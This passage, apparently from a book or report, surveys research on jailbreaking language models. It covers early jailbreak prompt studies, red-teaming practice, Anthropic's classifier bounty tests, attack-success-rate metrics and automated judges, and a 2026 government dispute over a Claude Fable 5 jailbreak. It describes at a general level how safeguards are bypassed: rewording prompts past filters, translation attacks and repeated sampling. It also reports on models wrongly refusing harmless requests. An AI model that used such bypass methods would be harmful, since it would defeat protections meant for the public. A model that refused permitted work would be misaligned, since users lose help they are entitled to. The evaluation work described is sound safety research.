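The experiment is large but uses only 390 different questions. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, the jailbreak prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average is less impressive when compared with the control. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked plainly, because the policy restricted subjects such as legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model often discussed without a jailbreak. On political lobbying, a plain question could work better than a jailbreak prompt, since some of the prompts made the model more likely to refuse. Wei and colleagues had chosen requests that the models nearly always refused, so their figures are much better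 evidence of how well the attacks worked.

OpenAI evidently noticed the prompts, because after an update in November 2023, 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% back to 86%. OpenAI's changes seem to have been better at detecting particular texts than at detecting their purpose.

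### Why people did it

A collection of prompts gives little evidence of people's motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They first looked for the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

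The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They tagged more than 2,000 passages and grouped the tags until new interviews added little. They identified 12 strategies, 35 techniques and five features of red-teaming: people test limits, mean no harm, work by hand, rely on others' discoveries and have what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", mixing things together without knowing quite why the result works.

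People had not yet agreed on a name for this. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking. One compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". They mostly did it out of curiosity and for fun, and some also hoped to make the models safer.

Inie and colleagues found that their interviewees meant no harm, but they concede that a person with criminal plans would hardly have told them so. They also studied people who published their work, which leaves out anyone with a reason to hide it. Shen and colleagues, who read private Discord servers, saw some users ask others not to post prompts publicly in case the developers noticed. So the interviews support the claim that many early jailbreakers were hobbyists, but don't establish what share of the total they made up. The sample was also mostly male. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men,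 and only four agreed to take part.

Jailbreaking needed no special training, which was new in hacking. Inie and colleagues cite a separate study of 92 users in which people with no computing background jailbroke models effectively, although those who thought they knew more about it tended to do better. They also cite an automated tool that used ordinary persuasion techniques from social science and outperformed algorithmic attacks. Developers therefore cannot assume that attackers will be technically skilled.

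### "Security theater"

By the end of 2023, red teaming had become part of US policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned it eight times. Feffer and colleagues objected that there was no agreement on what it involved. The order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, but did not specify which flaws, who should look for them, how long they should have, or what a company should do with the results.

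A survey of red-teaming practice, which included six real exercises, found little consistency. Some companies ran one round of tests and others ran several. Some gave testers a specific danger to investigate, and others told them to look for anything harmful. The findings depended largely on who or what did the testing. Experts looked longer at fewer subjects than crowdworkers did, and automated attackers found what their classifiers had learned to recognise. Only half of the exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and one, Anthropic's crowdworker study, released its full set of attacks.

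Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They think red teaming is a valuable umbrella term for many kinds of testing and allow that companies may do it well in private, but they question how much a company or regulator can claim from it in public. If a company announces only that it "red-teamed" a model, the public cannot tell whether 50 experts spent a month on it or five contractors spent an afternoon.

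Red teams do find flaws, including serious ones that other tests missed, and their own case studies support this. But this only partly answers the objection, because finding ten flaws does not show how many are left. A test would answer it better if it had a stated danger, a definition of success fixed beforehand, a reason for the testers to try hard, and published results. In 2025 Anthropic published the results of two tests that came fairly close to meeting these criteria.

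### Paying people to break a classifier

Both tests were about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that bypass safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the tests focused on these because a person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. A method that works on one question in ten would not help that person much.

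For the first test, Anthropic offered 405 invited people up to $15,000 to attack a model guarded by prototype classifiers, which it had made by further training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When answers needed a similar level of detail to the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six.

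The well-known figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this test is cautious. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. More importantly, the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did, and refusing most requests can by itself make a system very secure.

Anthropic then built more practical classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, the model refused 14% of attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so this evidence doesn't show that either system has both the prototype's resistance and the later version's practicality.

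The first test also exposed a real flaw in the product that the test's designers were not looking for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but when the researchers investigated, they found that the classifier had worked. A programming error in the surrounding software had let users receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier flagged it.

The second test was open to the public and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight. The company estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. Including the time spent by people who gave up would raise the estimated effort per universal jailbreak, by an amount that depends on how long they tried.

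Universal jailbreaks did exist for these classifiers. However, the successful answers contained less of the expected detail than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions, and slightly more on the other. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because the attackers moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. By contrast, the more recent 2026 test of 28 jailbreaks found that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

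Anthropic also says it had not run this kind of test on the classifiers it was about to release. Those classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to beat. Anthropic tested them separately with automated attacks and a bug bounty, and testers found several methods that extracted some information, usually of much lower quality. It then fixed the weaknesses the testers had used.

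How fast a company can make such repairs may matter as much as how many it needs. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the first test and split them by date into two halves. It had a model write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, then trained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of prompts in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though releasing it could take days. It also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

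This goes further than what OpenAI seems to have done in 2023, when slight rewording made old prompts work again. But the attackers in the later half were working on the same system at about the same time. Anthropic expects that some future methods will get around this kind of defence entirely.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Developers have an interest in the results when they test their own products, and outsiders can rarely compare products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, in partnership with several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

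If every system fails, success rates can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, so AISI measures how long an expert needs to break them. Its testers attacked two systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, because the testers had to invent a new method.

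The comparison covers only two systems, which AISI does not name, and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not give a rate of improvement for the industry. The same testers found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar spread, with some providers' latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Within a single system, safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests on other subjects than for those about biology. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it uses them.

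Measuring a system's resistance in hours of expert time also assumes that an expert does the work by hand. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Perez and colleagues had used the same basic idea four years earlier to get offensive replies from a chatbot. Once someone has built such a tool, each further attack may take much less human effort, and the number of attempts and the cost of computing may become better measures than hours.

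Outside testers from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI attacked versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, as did red-teamers whom Anthropic found through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Independent testing makes it harder for a developer to choose an easy test. But it doesn't solve the disclosure problem that Feffer and colleagues raised, because AISI withholds the names of the systems and the details of the attacks. There are good reasons for that, but customers can't learn from AISI's report which product took seven hours to break and which took ten minutes.

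### Which early findings have lasted

The claim that scale alone will not make models safe has held up best. AISI compared the general ability of a range of models with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship. Differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). This result fits the argument of Wei and colleagues much better than it fits the trend Anthropic found in its RLHF models in 2022, which was doubtful even at the time.

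The mismatched generalisation explanation has also held up, and it now applies to the safeguards around a model. AISI notes that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the user and the model share a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. This is almost exactly the parity problem that Wei and colleagues described. The competing objectives explanation is harder to assess. It correctly predicts that jailbreaks still work on models with much more safety training, but other explanations would predict this too.

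Filters are better regarded now than they were in 2023. That year, Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards, and the best of them lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by only 9 percentage points. By early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers were stopping most of the attacks that got past the model. They probably did better because Anthropic trained them on jailbreaks and concentrated on a few dangerous subjects, while the earlier tools were general-purpose. Someone who relies on a general-purpose filter today, or who is worried about a subject the classifiers do not cover, may still have protection closer to that of 2023.

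The people who jailbreak models may no longer be mostly hobbyists. By May 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and paying outside firms to watch black markets for methods on sale. The curious amateurs whom Inie and colleagues interviewed may still be active, but there are now also professionals who sell jailbreaks to developers or to other buyers.

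## How a successful jailbreak is measured

Most red-teaming studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test requests, that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks:

```
attack success rate = number of successes / number tried
```

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number tried, and researchers choose what to count in each. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests, the number tried could be 500 attempts or 50 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas studies usually report the share of requests for which an attack reached its goal.

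### Choosing the requests

The requests in a test should differ from one another, have an answer, and ask for something the model is supposed to refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that popular collections often failed to meet at least one of these criteria. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests, 24 asked how to make a bomb, so a method that worked on that subject could count as 24 successes. Another set included a question about whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but listed no symptoms.

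Requests that no rule forbids can inflate a success rate much more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% succeeded without any jailbreak. One request asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those rates are weak evidence about safeguards if most of the requests gave the models no clear reason to refuse.

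### How 2% becomes 87%

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer on 2% of attempts, whatever the request, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that 100 attempts at the same request all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87, or 87%
```

A tester might make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests and get about 200 successes in 10,000 replies, spread across about 87 of the requests. The success rate is then about 2% per attempt and about 87% per request. The per-attempt rate is the better guide to what happens when someone asks once, and the per-request rate is the better guide when someone can keep asking and needs only one success.

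*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every attempt works, rather than if at least one does. This measures how dependable an attack is, and extra attempts can only lower the rate. If an attack works 90% of the time, the success rate over five attempts is above 99.9% when one success is enough, but 59% when all five have to work.

Models refuse some requests much more reliably than others, so real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes. Suppose a model always answers two of the 100 requests and never answers the other 98. The attack succeeds on 2% of requests after one attempt at each, and still on 2% after 100 attempts at each. When the average success rate for single attempts is 2%, 87% is the most a tester should expect from repeating the same attack 100 times, and any variation between requests lowers the expected rate. The simple formula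 fits only attempts at randomly chosen requests, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these separately from repeated attempts at one request.

People learn from failed attempts, so their later attempts may be better. But a platform that notices a run of suspicious requests may close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

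Repeating a request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, a lenient judge counted at least one reply as a success for every request, and a stricter judge did so for half of them.

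A new attack can look strong because its inventors allowed it more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper had taken the best of 392 replies to each request for its own method, but only a single reply for the rival. In their own test on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually random replies, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the large comparison had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap may not mean that the jailbreak works better than repeating a plain request.

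The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack allowed up to 25 replies per request scored 32 percentage points higher than a rival allowed only one. When both were allowed at most five, it scored 50 points lower. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched for prompts, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

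### Who decides what worked

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. Keyword matching is consistent, but it cannot distinguish an answer from nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with attacks that translate a request into another language. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. When they read 50 replies selected from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

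Human raters can recognize that a reply that only translates the question doesn't answer it, and researchers usually treat their judgments as the standard. But human rating is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 replies. Raters also follow whatever definition the researchers give them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters judged whether the model had tried to comply, so a malicious program that would never run could count as harmful. Few studies of thousands of replies can afford experts who could tell whether an answer would work.

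Most studies now use a language model to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, either a general-purpose model with grading instructions or a classifier trained for the job. A judge's precision is the share of its reported successes that people also consider successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it detects. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared both types of judge with human verdicts on 596 replies. The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few successes, but about one in six of those it reported were false. Three general-purpose models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

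If 100 of 200 replies were real successes, then at those levels of accuracy the classifier would label about 117 as successes, and the general-purpose model with the lowest recall would label six or seven. A study could therefore report a success rate of 58% or 3% for the same replies, depending on which judge it used.

### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to bring some order to this. Their success rates are now history, but researchers still use their judges.

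*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated red teaming, with little overlap between the methods each paper compared. It introduced 510 harmful tasks and used them to test 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It also set a fixed length for the models' replies, which earlier papers had not standardised. With keyword-style judges, length alone could change a success rate by up to 30%, perhaps because a longer reply has more room for a phrase that looks like a refusal.

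HarmBench's other correction was a classifier that checks whether the reply carries out the particular task. It agreed with people on 93.2% of a set of labelled replies, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4 and 69.9% for one that mostly looked for refusals. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code with bugs, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a model's safety separate from its ability. A high HarmBench score therefore shows that the model was willing to help, but not that its help was any good.

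StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, puts usefulness into the score. They chose 313 requests that leading models refused and whose answers a person could check. A grader then marks whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion:

```
score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2
```

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always gets an overall score of 0. A non-refusing reply rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625, the average of the two ratings. A rambling reply that never refuses but contains nothing specific or convincing also scores 0.

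The table compares several judges with the human raters in this study, on the same scale from 0 to 1. A positive average difference means that the judge rated jailbreaks as more successful than the human raters did.

| Judge | Average difference from people | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 |
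| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Keyword matching was off by more than half the scale on average. The moderation tool erred in the other direction, probably because it looks for offensive content and dangerous instructions can be politely worded. HarmBench's classifier did almost as well as the StrongREJECT rubric, although the comparison used StrongREJECT's own requests.

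The rubric has a gap, because an answer can be convincing without being correct. If the maths tutor confidently gives the wrong answer, "43", with full working, the response is specific and may well be convincing, so a grader that can't do the sum would give it a high score.

### Judges under attack

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT's rubric matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%. The team behind JADES also created that set of replies, which might have favoured it, but JADES also came first on another team's set.

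That other set contained 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, gives one overall verdict on each reply. It was right 85.5% of the time, but a program that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. People agreed with only 65% of the judge's "success" verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average when classifying replies to attacks. However, people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and the accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The test therefore left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result shows that judges are poor at sorting doubtful cases, and it does not contradict Mu's much higher figures for more ordinary mixtures of replies.

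False alarms inflate the measured success rate especially when a study allows many attempts at each request. If a model never gave a harmful answer but a judge wrongly flagged 1% of its replies, and the judge's errors were independent, 100 attempts at each request would produce a "success" for 63% of the requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed replies in the first set. Real errors are less independent, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the apparent success of an attack based on many attempts came from false alarms.

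One remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a study reports a 60% success rate and human reviewers confirm only half of those successes, the corrected rate is 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes the judge missed, so a judge with very low recall would still make a weak safeguard look strong.

A correction also has to use the judge's precision on the model being tested, because a judge's errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, where attacks succeed on half of the attempts against each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%, which makes the second system look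 safer. A similar problem arose in one study, where two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must measure the same thing, with attempts counted by the same rule, and they must measure it accurately for each system and attack. Few pairs of published studies seem to meet both conditions. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that researchers often leave technical settings unreported, so even repeating a study under its original conditions can take a lot of work.

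### Answers that get worse

Souly and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse by applying 37 of them to a model that did not refuse requests, so any change in its scores had to come from a change in its ability to answer. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most. This helps to explain the near-perfect success rates in early papers, whose judges gave full credit to replies that complied but were useless.

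Nikolić and colleagues later measured this loss, which they called the jailbreak tax. The Llama models they tested ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not lose less. This suggested that the tax might continue to protect against misuse as models improved.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, found that more capable models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. On five sets of science questions, mostly about biology, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and the more capable models were better at working out what it said. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy to the strongest automated attack.

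The loss of performance varied by kind of task. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, the average loss was 40%. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from building a weapon, and used the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. The researchers advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe. That advice is sensible because the loss is already small for the strongest attack.

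### Measuring more than success

Xu and colleagues examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys in *SoK* and found that 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They proposed a broader scoring system, Security Cube, which adds measures for attacks, defences and judges, including the resources each needs to run.

One of the additions is stability, which is the standard deviation of an attack's success rates across different requests. Suppose one attack works half the time on every request, while another always works on half of the requests and never on the others. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The difference matters to an attacker because repeating the first attack would eventually make it work on every request, while repeating the second wouldn't help. Stability has to be read alongside the success rate,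 because an attack that always fails also has a standard deviation of 0.

Security Cube also measures how well an attack carries over from one model to another. If it succeeds on 60% of requests to the model it was designed for and 15% of requests to a different one, the transfer ratio is 0.25. For defences, the main score is the share of successful attacks that the defence removes:

```
defence success rate = (rate before − rate after) / rate before
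```

A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10% scores 75%, and so does one that cuts it from 4% to 1%, although the first still lets through ten times as many attacks. Xu and colleagues evaluate a judge by the difference between the success rate calculated from its verdicts and the rate calculated from human verdicts. This can make an inaccurate judge look accurate, because ten false alarms and ten missed successes cancel out. Precision and recall would reflect both kinds of error.

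A defence can earn a high score by always producing safe but uninformative replies, so Security Cube also measures how well the model still does ordinary tasks.

### Harmless requests refused

An AI tutor that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to students. The opposite error to a jailbreak is a wrongful refusal, in which the model turns down a request it should have answered. Several benchmarks measure wrongful refusals with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that these benchmarks mostly test each request separately, so they can't show whether a slight rewording would have changed the model's response.

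Wrongful refusals are also hard to judge, because a model can chat pleasantly about the risks of a task without ever explaining how to do it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count such a reply as a refusal if it withholds the core of what the user asked for. Keyword matching would probably count it as an answer, which would make the model look more helpful on harmless requests and easier to jailbreak on harmful ones.

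*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models wrongly refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Wrongful refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with compliance rates (r = −0.032). Airavata, the model with the highest rate of wrongful refusals, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests, so frequent refusals don't guarantee that a model refuses the right requests. The harmless requests were chosen to look risky, so Airavata would presumably refuse less often in everyday use.

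Although the two error rates aren't correlated across models, making a single system's classifier stricter will usually block more innocent questions as well as more attacks. This happened when Anthropic retrained a classifier on recent jailbreaks.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many people because most requests are harmless. If a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a wrongful refusal rate of 1% blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Reporting only blocked attacks omits these refusals, while a low refusal rate alone may come from a model that answers anything. Developers can easily improve either figure by worsening the other, so an evaluation of a safeguard needs both, measured on the same version with the same settings.

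### Checking a headline percentage

Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for translation attacks on language models, using keyword matching. Their paper gives enough detail to check what that figure means.

| What to check | Answer for the 96.0% |
|---|---|
| Which requests did the researchers use? | 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, without near-duplicates |
| Which models did they test? | Three small open-weight models, two of them from 2023 |
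| How often did plain requests work? | 12.7% of the time, with one reply each and the same judge |
| How many attempts did each request get? | Four, of which one had to succeed |
| What did the judge count as a success? | Any reply without a listed phrase of refusal |
| How often was the answer useful? | 2.7% of the time, according to a model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
| How accurate were the judges on these replies? | Unknown; the study had no independent human labels for them |

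The last row also applies to the 2.7%, so that figure should not replace the 96.0% as the true rate. Estimating the true rate would require people to label a sample of the replies for each model and attack.

If the headline is about a defence, the reader also needs to know how often the defence wrongly refuses requests, and whether the attackers knew about it and had time to adapt.

A study that fails these checks can still be useful. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, red teaming often aims only to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed harmful answer is enough for that, and the developer can start fixing the weakness without knowing how often the attack succeeds.

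## How serious a jailbreak is, and the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

An attack success rate measures how often a jailbreak works but not how serious it is. In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was led to two of Anthropic's models going offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow, or non-universal, one works only for particular requests or circumstances. A trick that gets the maths tutor to give a pupil the answer to any sum is universal, but one that only gets it to add up shopping lists is narrow.

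In its public contest of February 2025, Anthropic offered a larger prize for a universal jailbreak than for a set of different ones. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the first person to get answers to all eight questions with different jailbreaks would earn $10,000, and the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak would earn $20,000.

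People disagree about how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper on the June dispute, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. Some early ChatGPT prompts met this standard, since users could attach them to a question about almost anything. Anthropic uses the word for a method that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. A method that unblocked all of a model's hacking abilities, but nothing about poisons, would be universal in Anthropic's sense and reach only the middle step of CNAS's three-step scale.

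A jailbreak's breadth also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A narrow jailbreak that reliably yields one working attack on a power grid is worse than a universal jailbreak of a model too weak to help with anything. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks "typically of low to moderate severity" because their narrowness limits the attacker. This rule of thumb is sensible but allows exceptions, and the US government thought it had found one.

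### How the models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

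Two days later Amazon told the government that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon both invests heavily in Anthropic and competes with it, as TechSpot points out. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

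The formal order came by letter at 5:21 p.m. It was an export control, which restricts supplying technology to foreigners, and it barred all foreign nationals from using either model. US rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

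On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The officials' case

Because the two models were the same underneath, Fable's safeguards were most of what kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public. If those safeguards failed, criminals and hostile governments could use an ordinary account to get abilities Anthropic had meant for vetted partners. Officials believed the safeguards had failed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.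 An official also told Axios that the government did not see rival models as national security threats because none had passed the bar Mythos set.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that before imposing the restriction, the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's reporting that Amodei did not sway officials because they felt they already had "proof". People close to Anthropic told Fox Business and Axios that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details.

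If the officials were right about what the bypass could do, asking for a pause was reasonable, because a company can restore a model a few days later but cannot undo a break-in. A simple jailbreak can also spread quickly once people know about it.

It is less clear what would have satisfied them. Sacks wanted a patch for one jailbreak, but one way out of the dispute that Axios described was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models at all. Axios added that this may be impossible, and the evidence supports that. The UK's AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025, and CNAS reports that AISI needed only six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CNAS attributes the weakness to machine learning itself. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples teaches it to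 make that distinction correctly in every case. An order that lasted until Fable's safeguards were impossible to bypass would therefore have been a permanent ban.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic said it had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

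Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected that the process for doing so should be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

By 30 June Anthropic also had evidence that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, a detail that was not in the first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

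These tests are the best public evidence in the dispute. They show that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere. But because every model could do the task, the tests don't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code, or whether Fable's strongest abilities were still out of reach. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. That may well be right, but outsiders would need the report or a test of their own to confirm it.

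The word "narrow" is also open to question. The technique seems to have worked for one kind of task, finding and repairing flaws, but a user could presumably apply it to many different programs.

Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But according to CNAS, the company reported in its Fable 5 model card that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic presumably did not consider this method broad enough to call universal.

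### What outside experts could see

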